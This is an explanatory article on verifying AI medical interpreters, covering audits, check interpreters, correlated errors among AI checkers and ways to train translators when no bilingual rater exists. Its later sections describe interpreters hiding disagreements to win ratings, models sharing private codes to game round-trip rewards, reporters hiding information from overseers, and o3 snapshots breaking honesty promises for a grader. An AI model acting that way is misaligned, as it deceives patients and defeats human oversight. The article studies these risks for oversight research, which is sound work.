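| What goes wrong | What the patient says back | What the doctor hears | Does teach-back expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Twice a day" becomes "twice a week" | "Twice a week" | "Twice a week" | Yes |
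| The interpreter drops the rash | "I stop if I feel dizzy" | "I stop if I feel dizzy" | Only if the doctor notices what is missing |
| "Dizzy" becomes *mareada*, which the patient takes to mean nauseated | "I stop if I'm *mareada*" | "I stop if I feel dizzy" | No |
| "Twice a day" becomes "twice a week", and the system then adjusts her reply to match the doctor's instruction | "Twice a week" | "Twice a day" | No |

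The last error is a particular risk with language models that use the earlier conversation as context. A developer could have a separate system translate the patient's explanation without access to what the doctor said. This might prevent the adjustment, but that system could still translate *mareada* as "dizzy".

To catch omissions, the doctor can ask about each important point without giving away the answer. If she asks "What would make you stop taking the pills?", a patient who never heard about the rash probably won't mention it, and the doctor will be listening for it. Checking often also helps. One obstetrician interviewed by Mehandru and colleagues checks after every two or three sentences during complicated consent discussions, instead of waiting until the end of a half-hour conversation.

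Patients can sometimes show what they have understood without going through the interpreter. The doctor whose clinic had no Marshallese interpreter asked her patients to mime or draw it. A patient can also sort pills into a weekly box or draw up a dose in a syringe while the doctor watches. This works well for doses, but a patient can't easily demonstrate that she would stop taking a drug if she got a rash.

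A human interpreter may notice confusion that the doctor misses. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) advises clinicians to assess the patient's understanding together with the interpreter and to encourage interpreters to raise safety concerns.

Asking families to explain the information in their own words is much more useful than asking whether they have understood, but staff do it less often. *Interpreter use in Nordic paediatric oncology care* (Jakobsson, Ventovaara and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 453 nurses and doctors at children's cancer centres between 2016 and 2022. About two-thirds were sometimes or often unsure whether a family had received the correct information through an interpreter. Just over half often asked families whether they had understood, but only 10–22%, depending on the country, often asked them to explain in their own words.

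### Replies that don't fit

Some errors are so absurd that a doctor who heard them would ask again. In 2023, Brandenberger, Stedman and colleagues tested Google Translate with a role-played visit about a feverish child (*Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations*, 2025). The app transcribed "little one" as "Italy won" and translated an Urdu-speaking parent's remark about two or three extra nappies as "between one and 2000 diapers".

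Plausible substitutions raise no such suspicion. In the recordings from Northern California, one doctor heard that a breathless patient had chest pain when the patient had said there was none. Chest pain fits breathlessness, so nothing in the reply suggested an error.

The app also showed each speaker a transcript of their own words, which they could check without knowing the other language. Across five languages, it misinterpreted 89 of 545 paragraphs. The transcripts revealed 55 of these errors, and repeating the paragraph corrected 39 of them. The other 34 errors were only in the translation, so the transcripts didn't reveal them.

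Transcripts revealed 22 of the 26 errors in Spanish but only 5 of the 17 in Mandarin, where a larger share arose during translation. Interpreters and clinicians fluent in both languages checked the transcripts, and each test took about three hours. A sick patient would probably notice fewer errors, and a patient who can't read would get no help from a transcript.

Rephrasing a sentence can correct translation errors that repeating it would not. The app translated a French sentence meaning that a child was really congested as "he is really pissed off", but translated it correctly when the word for "really" was removed. In Urdu and Mandarin, it translated a question about a child's drinking as one about alcohol, but asking about "feeding" caused no problem. A doctor who gets a strange answer should ask again in different words. Asking about an important symptom in two ways can also reveal an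 error that sounds plausible, if the answers conflict.

### Repairing a sentence together

Researchers have turned this kind of cooperation into formal procedures for written text. Morita and Ishida (2009), in *Improvement and Performance Evaluation of Collaborative Translation Protocol*, had pairs of people with no common language repair machine translations together. They used software from the Language Grid, a Japanese project that provides translation services online. The procedure works like this:

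1. The writer's sentence goes through machine translation.
2. The reader decides whether the result is understandable. If it isn't, the writer rephrases the original.
3. If it is, the reader rewrites it in natural language.
4. The software translates the rewritten version back for the writer.
5. The writer accepts it if the meaning is right. Otherwise she rephrases the original and they try again, up to a fixed limit.

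In one example, a Japanese sentence meaning "He needed a week to get over his cold" came out as "He was necessary to correct a cold for 1 week." The English reader took this to mean that he should recover within a week. The writer saw the misunderstanding in the back-translation and rephrased her sentence, and the reader then wrote "It needs 1 week to recover from his cold." The writer accepted this, although it had lost the past tense and a doctor reading it couldn't tell whether the man still had a cold.

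Three pairs worked on 100 sentences in each of two language combinations. From Japanese into English, they accepted a translation 70% of the time, and bilingual judges rated 83% of the accepted translations fully accurate, compared with 53% of the original machine translations. From Japanese into Chinese, they accepted a translation 62% of the time, and 91% of those were fully accurate, compared with 36% of the originals. Some of this improvement may come from leaving out the sentences the pairs gave up on, which were probably harder.

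The procedure can also damage a good translation. Of the 210 English translations that the pairs accepted, six conveyed little or none of the original meaning. Five of those six had been fully accurate before the pair worked on them.

The MonoTrans2 system used groups of people instead of pairs. In *The Value of Monolingual Crowdsourcing in a Real-World Translation Scenario*, Hu, Resnik and colleagues (2011) tested it on emergency text messages in Haitian Creole from the 2010 earthquake. English speakers marked phrases that looked wrong and suggested better ones. Creole speakers rephrased the marked parts or explained them with pictures and links, and both groups voted on the candidates. Of the 60 test messages that went through the full process, 23 ended up with fully accurate translations, up from 15. The other 37 still lost some meaning, and the groups translated only about 300 words a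 day.

These methods depend on someone noticing that a sentence looks wrong. *Improving Translation via Targeted Paraphrasing* (Resnik, Buzek and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a political "virtual tie" translated into French as a virtual necktie. A French reader can spot that error without seeing the English, but she can't spot a missing warning or a wrong but plausible dose. The paper excludes medical reports from the method's intended uses because they need a qualified bilingual translator's approval.

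### A second interpreter

A check interpreter listens to the working interpreter and speaks up when a rendering is wrong. In legal disputes, each side may bring its own, so each principal has someone who understands both languages and works only for that side. A hospital that struggles to find one Burmese interpreter is unlikely to find two, so it would have to reserve check interpreters for its most serious conversations.

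There is little direct evidence of how many errors a second interpreter catches. *Linguistic Barriers in U.S. Neuropsychological Assessment*, a review, suggests that a "shadow" interpreter who doesn't take part in the conversation might reduce other people's errors, but notes that nobody has yet tested this in clinical practice.

The closest evidence comes from studies of people reviewing written translations. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), researchers planted errors in translations to see whether reviewers were paying attention. Reviewers using the paper's new method marked the planted error in only 56% of cases, though they scored the damaged version lower than the original in 86%. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), reviewers passed about two-thirds of the checks when 12 errors were planted in every 100 segments. An interpreter listening live can't reread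 a sentence, so she might well catch fewer.

Showing a second reviewer the first one's marks can make their reviews more consistent, but the second reviewer may also accept marks that are wrong. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found that reviewers agreed more closely after revising earlier error marks. But when the researchers added false marks to correct text, reviewers typically left 9% of them unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 14% in English-to-German ones. A hospital that wants an independent opinion should have the second reviewer finish before seeing the first one's marks.

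### Recordings and random samples

Reviewers need the original audio in both languages. The AI interpreter's transcript is a poor substitute because it repeats whatever the system misheard, so the translation will match the transcript even where both are wrong.

Recordings also contain private medical information, and some patients will speak less freely if they know someone may listen later. Hospitals should ask for consent and let patients refuse recording without losing the interpreter. They should also count refusals, because the recordings may not represent all patients.

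Reviewers should choose recordings at random, since complaints reveal only the errors that somebody noticed. If they check 3,000 randomly chosen segments and find no critical errors, the upper limit on the true rate is 3/3,000, or about one critical error per 1,000 segments, at 95% confidence, by the 3/*n* rule used in testing before deployment. If they find one, the limit is about 1.6 per 1,000.

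Even at a rate of one critical error per 1,000 segments, about one in ten 100-segment consultations would contain a critical error. The calculation also treats segments as independent, but errors tend to cluster. Three thousand segments from 30 conversations provide much less information than one segment from each of 3,000 conversations, because a difficult accent or a misunderstood topic can affect a whole visit.

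The figure also applies only to the sample as a whole. If just 60 of the segments were in Somali, the error rate in Somali could be as high as 5%. The overall figure is valid only if reviewers catch every critical error. If they catch only 56%, the limit rises from 1 to about 1.8 per 1,000.

Review helps the patient only if somebody acts on the errors found. When a reviewer discovers that a patient heard the wrong dose, a clinician should contact the patient that day with a qualified interpreter. A hospital that reviews its recordings once a quarter may improve its system, but the review will come too late to help many of the patients on those recordings.

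### Planted phrases and incident reports

A hospital can test an AI interpreter already in use by having a staff member play a patient. The staff member mentions a dose of fifteen milligrams, denies chest pain and uses a word such as *mareada*. Bilingual reviewers decide beforehand which translations are acceptable. The hospital should never plant a false instruction in a real consultation, because a patient might follow it.

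Repeating the same phrases after each software update shows whether the system has got worse on them. The hospital should also keep some phrases secret and replace them regularly, because a vendor that knows the whole list could improve the system on those phrases and little else.

Planted errors can also measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose a hospital mixes deliberately altered translations in with the ones under review, and its reviewers catch 56% of the alterations. If they also find 28 real errors, the true number is probably nearer 50. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

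Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. In 2026, ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, expanded its reporting network to cover AI errors and near misses. Its staff investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers and regulators about hazards.

But people can report only the errors they notice. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly hospital safety and quality managers, about AI tools of all kinds. Over the previous year, 31% had seen an output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% weren't sure whether they had. This uncertainty is probably greater with interpreting, so a low number of reports is very weak evidence that a system is safe.

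### When two models make the same mistake

A second AI model costs far less than a second interpreter and can check every sentence. Chopra and colleagues also tested error detection by having a committee of models vote. How much a second checker adds depends on how many errors it catches that the first one misses.

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of critical errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the errors. But if the second checker misses 60% of the errors the first one missed, both will miss 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, or 120 out of 1,000 critical errors instead of 40.

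Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that covers the cases in between:

joint misses = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two checkers' miss rates, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. When both miss rates are 20%, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16*r*, so the 12% case corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

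Gorbett and colleagues measured how often pairs of models accepted the same false statement, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". Across 15 open models, the correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.25. With that correlation, our two checkers would jointly miss 8% of errors, twice as many as if their errors were independent. The correlation could be higher or lower for translation.

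Buying the second model from a different company may not help much. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairs from different model families had less correlated errors than those from the same family. But with one reading method, the different-family pairs shared only slightly fewer mistakes (8.9% versus 9.8%), and with another they shared more (8.9% versus 8.4%). A more accurate checker is often better. In our example, replacing one checker with another that misses only 10% would reduce joint misses from 8% to 5%, even if the correlation stayed the same.

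Other studies found that models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. If this trend has continued, newer checkers will miss fewer errors, but a larger share of the errors they miss will be ones that other checkers also miss.

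Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to only about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the test's items, about 5%. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item. A unanimous panel can therefore give a hospital much more confidence than it should.

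Evidence from translation is more encouraging. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) compared four models' English translations of Pali scriptures. In 150 passages, at least one model's translation contained a major error, but the researchers found no passage where all four did. They judged only 278 of the 600 translations of those passages, because the rest fell below their threshold for review, so they may have missed some shared errors.

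Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared mistakes without a bilingual reviewer. A hospital could ask each checker whether the Spanish says "twice a day" and, separately, whether it says "twice a week". These can't both be true of the same instruction, so a checker that accepts both has made an error. But the test won't catch a checker that accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one, because those responses are consistent with each other.

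People can share mistakes too. Two interpreters from Bolivia might both misunderstand a Cuban patient's *intoxicado*. A hospital should choose reviewers who know the patient's regional dialect, and use them to measure how many errors all of its AI checkers miss.

### AI scribes and the medical record

Many clinicians now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the medical note. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, tested how these scribes handle an interpreter's errors. Three Spanish-speaking medical students acted out five scripted consultations as patient, clinician and interpreter, with 20 deliberate interpreting errors. The researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes, which could hear both languages.

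One scribe copied 11 of the 20 script errors into its notes (55%) and the other copied 12 (60%). Counting each error once per scribe, they copied errors in what the patient said in 18 of 20 cases, compared with 5 of 20 for errors in what the clinician said. They copied omissions more often than additions.

| What the speaker said | What the interpreter said | What the notes recorded |
|---|---|---|
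| Patient's parent: his throat itches | His throat is burning | Both: burning |
| Patient's parent: he coughs at night and wheezes | He coughs at night | One: cough and wheezing. The other: cough only |
| Clinician: any black stools or bright red blood? | Any bright red blood? (The patient says no) | Both: no black stools and no bright red blood |
| Clinician: two Tylenol every six hours | Two Tylenol every four hours | Both: every six hours |

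An omitted question can become a false statement in the notes. The patient was never asked about black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding, yet both notes record that she had none. Rabotin and colleagues counted such cases as copied errors. Without them, the rates would be 45% and 55%.

They counted the Tylenol error as not copied because both notes gave the doctor's actual instruction. This may be the most misleading result in the table for later review, because the patient heard "every four hours" but anyone who reads the note will conclude that she received the right dose.

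A doctor's note can't confirm that the interpreting was accurate. Its account of what the patient said will match the doctor's memory even if the interpreter made a mistake, because both come from the interpreter's version. Its record of the doctor's own words doesn't show what the patient heard. Reviewers need to compare the original recordings. The doctor should also mark which statements in the note came through an interpreter, so that later clinicians know to ask again about anything important.

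The scribe that recorded the wheezing apparently got it from the Spanish. A scribe that hears both languages could be a useful check if it alerted the doctor whenever the two versions differed. These scribes recorded only one version, without alerting the doctor.

The study was small and scripted, so its percentages don't predict how often this happens in real clinics. It also used the scribe versions available in August 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

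### What the law requires

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Under its 2024 regulations, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Consent forms and most discharge instructions would meet at least one of these conditions.

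The rule covers only text, so it fits spoken AI interpreting poorly. For speech, the regulations require the hospital to offer a qualified interpreter, and their definition of one was plainly written for people. A hospital that relies on AI alone for a consent discussion therefore takes a legal risk as well as a medical one, and reviewing the recording later wouldn't necessarily remove it.

Courts have more developed procedures. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, an interpreter must be qualified and must swear or affirm to translate truthfully. The federal Court Interpreters Act lets a party request a sound recording of interpreted proceedings, and the judge decides whether to order one based on factors such as the interpreter's qualifications and the length and complexity of the case. If an interpreter can't communicate effectively with a witness or party, the judge must replace her. State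 courts have their own rules.

The official transcript usually contains only the English, so an appeal court can't check the interpretation without a recording of the original testimony. A lawyer who suspects an error should object immediately, because appeal courts are generally less willing to consider complaints that nobody raised at the trial. If the lawyer doesn't speak the witness's language, a check interpreter can point out errors in time for an objection.

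American courts have rejected evidence that police obtained through machine translation. An interpreter's blog post, *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), describes two cases. In Kansas in 2017, a state trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver whether he could search his car. The app used *buscar*, which is closer to "look for", so the question sounded more like "Can I find the car?" The driver agreed and the trooper found about 14 pounds of drugs, but a federal court excluded the evidence because the driver hadn't clearly consented. In 2021, a Pennsylvania appeal court upheld a similar decision in a case where the trooper hadn't used the professionally translated consent forms in his vehicle.

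These cases concern police searches and don't set a standard for medical consent. They do show that a person's "yes" may be weak evidence of consent if the question was mistranslated, and that the side that relied on the app can bear the consequences.

### Who answers for an error

A patient harmed by a mistranslation will usually hold the clinician and the hospital responsible first. In a legal review focused on Canada, Brandenberger and colleagues say that health professionals who use AI translation generally need to ensure that it is accurate and unlikely to cause harm. To limit their liability, they should do what a reasonable professional would do in similar circumstances with similar resources. Using Google Translate for an urgent problem at night, when no interpreter is available, is much easier to defend than using it for a planned operation because booking an interpreter was inconvenient.

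This standard also makes test results legally important. A doctor who uses an app in Spanish after it did well in local tests is in a stronger position than one who uses it in Somali after seeing that it often fails. Brandenberger and colleagues say that hospitals should train staff in the risks, offer alternatives to patients who decline AI, and make sure that nobody has to use it because other services are inadequate.

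Clinicians already expect to take the blame if a machine translation is wrong. A nephrologist who spoke to Mehandru and colleagues would probably use an interpreter for a complex consent discussion, because "Nobody would back me up for the Google Translate."

The vendor's share of responsibility depends on local law and the contract. Before deployment, a hospital should settle who pays for harm caused by a mistranslation, who investigates it, and how long the vendor keeps the recordings and a record of the software version. Without those records, the hospital may be unable to show whether the doctor misspoke, the system mistranslated her, or the patient misunderstood a correct translation.

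## Training an intermediary when no rater can judge its output

Bilingual reviewers can test, audit and correct an AI interpreter. In a 2020 thought experiment about Klingon, Paul Christiano considered what developers could do without such reviewers.

### Translating Klingon

Developers train a language model on large amounts of English and Klingon text until it writes both fluently. None of the texts are translations of each other, and nobody speaks both languages. The model has probably learned a lot about what Klingon words mean, since it can continue a Klingon story sensibly. The developers want it to translate as well as it can and to say when it is unsure. If a Klingon word names an unfamiliar animal, for example, the model might explain that the animal is small, well known to Klingons and perhaps a bit like a frog.

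Human ratings don't help, because a rater who sees two English explanations of a Klingon sentence can't tell which is better, and the developers can't hire anyone who can. Christiano expected this problem to become common as models use data to learn things that no person knows.

Another option is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. Debate works best when the debaters can break a large disagreement into smaller ones until they reach a point the judge can settle. Suppose one debater says that the Klingon word *qapla* means "great success" and the other says "minor success". No single sentence settles this, so they would have to cite many passages that each slightly favour one meaning. To understand any of those passages, the judge must know what its other words mean, and the debaters may disagree about those too. The model may also be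 unable to produce the evidence, just as a Spanish speaker who knows a word can't list all the conversations that taught her its meaning.

Christiano tentatively proposed training a second model, called a helper:

1. While the main model trains on Klingon, the helper learns to explain Klingon phrases in English.
2. A person who knows no Klingon reads a passage with the helper's explanations and guesses the next word.
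3. Training adjusts the helper so that the person's guesses improve.
4. The person then uses the helper to judge proposed translations, and these judgements train the translator.

The developers can score the guesses without knowing Klingon because the text contains the next word. But a helper can improve the guesses without explaining anything correctly. It could name the next word. Or, as one commenter suggested, if a text lists fruits and the next word is "pineapple", the helper could claim that the text describes a spiky fruit that people put on pizza. The person would guess correctly but believe something false about the text.

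To prevent this, the developers need a prior, a judgement made before training about which helpers are more plausible. This prior would have to favour helpers that explain meanings over those that pass on answers. Christiano had no credible way to specify such a prior for complex programs.

Another commenter proposed a debate in which each side writes a complete English–Klingon dictionary, and the judge picks a random Klingon passage and decides which dictionary is more useful for understanding it. Christiano replied that this was close to his helper, but that making debaters write whole dictionaries repeatedly would take too many resources. He also thought a dictionary captures too little of what a speaker knows, since a person with a Spanish–English dictionary is a mediocre translator. He preferred a model that answers questions about meaning, and he would measure its usefulness by how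 well it helps someone predict the next word. Those changes turn the dictionary debate back into his own proposal. He conceded that he had been a little too pessimistic about translation, where it might be good enough to use a crude prior that the helper should mostly explain what terms mean.

### Translation without paired texts

Researchers had already built systems that learn to translate without paired sentences. In *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017) started with a rough word-for-word dictionary that software had inferred from patterns in separate English and French texts. They then trained a model to restore sentences whose words they had dropped or shuffled, and to reconstruct sentences from its own faulty translations of them. They also trained another component to identify a sentence's language from the model's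 internal representation of it, and trained the model to make that identification fail. This pushed the two languages towards a shared representation. As the model's translations improved, they became better training material for the next round.

On one standard English–French test, the system scored 15.1 out of 100 for overlap with human translations. That is low, but it matched the score of a similar system trained on 100,000 paired sentences.

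In *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, Kim, Graça and Ney (2020) tested unsupervised systems on ten translation tasks. The systems did badly when the languages were very different or the two sets of training texts covered different subjects, and training on 50,000 paired sentences always produced a better system. Newer models may need fewer pairs, but a hospital that wants a better Somali interpreter should probably still pay for some translations. Christiano objected that these methods give a model no way to describe its doubts and may not draw on everything the model has learned.

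In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues studied when unsupervised translation is possible in principle, with whales in mind. They imagine a mermaid who speaks both whale and English, and count a translation as an error whenever it differs from hers. The learner can't see her translations. It has a collection of whale texts, a set of candidate translators and a prior that scores how plausible any English text is as a translation from whale. It chooses the candidate whose translations are most plausible overall.

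This can work because a wrong translation tends to cause contradictions elsewhere. In one example, a whale returns from the reef and mentions the many sea turtles there. If a translator renders "reef" as "ocean basin", the remark becomes implausible, because sea turtles don't live at the bottom of the ocean. The translator could mistranslate "sea turtles" too, but would then have to change whatever else the whales say about turtles.

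Goldwasser and colleagues proved error limits for two simplified kinds of language. In one, each sentence states a relation between two things, such as "sharks eat salmon". The error is at most on the order of

log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

Here *n* is the number of things the English texts mention, *r* the number the whale texts mention, *d* the average number of relations per thing, *m* the number of whale sentences, and α how closely the two languages' descriptions of the world match. More whale sentences shrink the second term but not the first, because no amount of text can distinguish two animals with the same pattern of predators and prey. A richer language has a larger *d*, so it is easier to translate.

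The other model assumes only that some texts are nonsense in both languages. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

(6/α) × max(1/*m*, 16/|*T*|) × ln(6|Θ|/δ)

In this formula, α is the fraction of texts excluded as nonsense, |*T*| is the number of possible whale texts before that exclusion, and |Θ| is the number of candidate translators. Suppose α is 10%, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates and we want 99% confidence. With a million possible texts, the formula guarantees only that the error is below 67%, even if the learner sees them all. With 100 million possible texts, and a sample of at least 6.25 million, the limit falls to 0.7%.

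These results assume that the correct translator is among the candidates and that the prior never rules out a correct translation. They also don't account for the computing time needed to find the best candidate. For medical interpreting, the most important assumption in the main analysis is that different originals always receive different translations. This excludes omissions, because an interpreter who drops the warning about a rash translates "take one pill twice a day, and stop if you get a rash" the same way as "take one pill twice a day". Even without that assumption, the omission would still be hard to detect, because the shorter instruction is plausible and contradicts nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues raise the possibility of two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

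In *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) test translators by how plausible their output is. They translate a conversation turn by turn and check whether the English makes more sense in its original order than when shuffled. In small experiments with constructed languages and human languages with little data, the results closely matched scores based on reference translations. The test could expose a translator that invents unrelated sentences. It would be risky as a training reward, because a translator could score well by making a confused patient sound coherent.

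### Rewards that a bad interpreter can earn

The simplest reward for training an AI interpreter is how satisfied both parties say they are. Suppose a patient says, "I'm not having this operation," and the system tells the doctor, "I'm a bit nervous about the operation." The doctor says, "That's normal, we'll take good care of you." The system tells the patient, "That's fine, we'll take good care of you without it." Both give the system five stars. An accurate interpreter would have revealed the disagreement and probably received lower ratings, so training on satisfaction would favour interpreters that hide disagreements.

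Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Ouvia*, measured how satisfaction changes when people learn how well a translation worked. English speakers who knew no Portuguese recorded short messages, such as a request to a pharmacist, and one of four AI systems translated each message. A Portuguese speaker answered questions about the translation, and a bilingual person marked the answers and scored the translation. The English speakers rated the translation from 1 to 5 for satisfaction, trust and willingness to use it, before and after seeing these results.

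| Senders | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|
| White Americans | 4.06 | 3.87 |
| Black Americans | 3.68 | 3.48 |
| Hindi speakers | 3.76 | 3.35 |

All three groups lowered their ratings after seeing the results, and the Hindi speakers lowered theirs about twice as much as the others, probably because they had received worse translations. Before seeing the results, the Hindi speakers had been slightly more satisfied than the Black Americans. A developer using only the first ratings would have had no reason to suspect that the system served Hindi speakers worst.

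The share of questions answered correctly predicted the final ratings much better than standard automatic scores did. This is partly an effect of the study's design, since the senders had just seen which answers were wrong. Comprehension questions are still a more promising reward than satisfaction, though in this study a bilingual person had to mark the answers.

Developers can also train on quality-estimation scores, but these can favor bad translations. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used MetricX, a leading quality-estimation model, to score faulty attempts to translate a sentence about gymnastics safety into Chinese. MetricX scores run from −25 to a perfect 0. A Korean translation scored −2.36 and an English paraphrase −3.08. A Chinese version with an invented clause saying that athletes need not worry about safety scored highest, at −2.05. An exact copy of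 the source sentence can get a perfect score, and for some languages, models trained on such scores learned to repeat the source.

Liu and colleagues repaired the reward by giving the lowest score to any output in the wrong language and adding points when the words of the original and the translation matched. An omission or invention then lowers the score. Their models translated better than a strong earlier model of the same size across 1,414 language directions. An interpreter trained this way might also lose points for a useful, clearly marked explanation. Someone also had to discover the faults before they could be repaired. Only a person who reads Chinese would notice an invented clause in a Chinese translation, though anyone can see when the output is in English instead.

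Round-trip translation avoids the need for a separate scoring model. Attia and Fikri (2026), in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, had a model translate English into another language and back, and rewarded it when the result matched the original. The smaller version of the model improved from an average of 33.5 to 36.5 out of 100 across six languages, including Wolof and Central Aymara, when scored against human translations it never saw in training.

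But the reward itself does not require a correct translation. Suppose *f* translates English into Vietnamese and *g* translates it back. Let *s* be any rule that swaps Vietnamese sentences, such as exchanging "twice a day" and "twice a week", and let *s*⁻¹ undo the swap. Then

*g*(*s*⁻¹(*s*(*f*(*x*)))) = *g*(*f*(*x*))

Two models can therefore share a private code, swapping the phrases in the translation and restoring them in the back-translation, and earn exactly the same reward as a pair that translates accurately. But the patient follows the swapped translation and takes the wrong dose.

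Attia and Fikri probably avoided such a code because their model had already learned from real translations, and their training method discouraged it from straying far from what it had learned. They also checked that the output looked fluent to a separate model of each language, but the Vietnamese for "twice a week" would pass that check even when it was the wrong translation. A safer design would use a back-translator from another source that never trains alongside the interpreter. The two couldn't develop a code together, though they could still make the same mistakes.

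### Getting a model to report what it knows

A model that has learned Vietnamese may represent internally that its translation omits the warning. The doctor would like to ask it, "Did you include everything I said?" and get a truthful answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) call the general problem of getting such answers "eliciting latent knowledge", which is also their paper's title.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond. A model predicts what the security camera will show after each possible action, and people choose the actions whose predicted video looks good. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the model must represent the trick, but the people see only a diamond. So the developers train a "reporter", an added part that answers questions using the model's internal calculations.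 They can train it only on situations simple enough for people to know the right answer.

A direct translator and a human simulator would do equally well in that training. The direct translator reports what the model has represented about the world, while the human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. An interpreter overseen by someone who speaks only English could learn either approach.

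| Question about the Vietnamese rendering | True answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it contain the number 15, which the doctor can see on the screen? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it contain the drug's brand name, which is spelled the same way? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it contain the warning about the rash? | No | No | Yes, because the sentence looks complete |

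The overseer can confidently check only the first two answers, and both reporters get them right. If she guesses wrong on the third, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces her mistake.

Rewarding the reporter for helping another AI system doesn't solve the problem, because the two can develop a private code here too. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes contest proposals of this kind. The reporter could hide information for its partner in the phrasing of its answers. If the developers remove differences in phrasing, it might instead encode the information in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

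Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found evidence that training can make models attend to what earns a high score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each snapshot on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Others learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

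A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the model's beliefs about the grader therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. The trend was weaker in some other tests, and a finished product would also have had safety training.

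These were coding tasks, but the same tendency would be hard to detect in an interpreter. When audio drops out, such a model might ask the speaker to repeat the sentence if it expects the grader to reward asking, but invent a plausible phrase if it expects the grader to reward a smooth conversation. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the two agree. Good results with bilingual graders therefore don't show what the model will do in a language where it expects only satisfaction ratings.

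### Holding the bilinguals back

Interpreting allows an experiment that Klingon doesn't. Researchers can train an interpreter as if no bilingual people existed, then bring them in to see what happened. Cotra proposed a version of this with English and French. For medical interpreting, it could work like this:

1. The researchers choose a language pair with plenty of qualified reviewers, such as English and Vietnamese.
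2. They recruit overseers who know only English and others who know only Vietnamese.
3. The overseers use one method, such as rating or debate, to train an interpreter. A cheaper version has them choose the best of several existing interpreters.
4. Bilingual reviewers then score the result on new conversations, without knowing which method produced it. Nobody uses their scores for training.
5. The researchers compare it with an interpreter trained on simple ratings from the same overseers and one trained on bilingual judgements.

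Suppose the interpreter trained on simple ratings makes 30 critical errors per 1,000 segments, and the one trained on bilingual judgements makes 10. If a new oversight method brings the number down to 18, it has closed 12/20, or 60%, of the gap. (These figures are invented.)

The reviewers should score the interpreter at several stages of training. If the overseers' approval keeps rising while critical errors start to increase, the interpreter is learning to please them in ways that make it less accurate. The researchers could also test whether the overseers prefer interpreters trained to smooth over conflict.

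Bilingual knowledge is hard to keep out of these experiments. If researchers try twenty oversight methods and report the one that bilingual reviewers score highest, the reviewers have helped to choose the interpreter. A fair test would apply the winning method to another language with new reviewers. Current models' training data also contains enormous numbers of translations. To imitate the Klingon case, researchers would have to filter these out or use a constructed language, as Paradise and colleagues did.

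Attia and Fikri ran a version of this experiment with an automatic score in place of human overseers. They trained on the English half of a collection of translations and kept the other half for testing. In one run, they rewarded the model using BLEURT, a learned measure of how similar two English sentences are. The model's BLEURT scores rose while the quality of its translations into Central Aymara collapsed, so anyone who saw only the scores would have thought the training had succeeded.

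Human overseers may do better than the Klingon case suggests. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Picinini and Castilho, 2025) found that people who saw only the translation and its context reached results comparable to those of bilingual evaluators. It also cites a subject expert who corrected 87% of sentences without seeing the original, and 96% of those corrections passed a bilingual check. But subject knowledge helps much less with omissions and plausible substitutions, so the experiment should report those errors separately.

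### Debate and critique with a judge who knows one language

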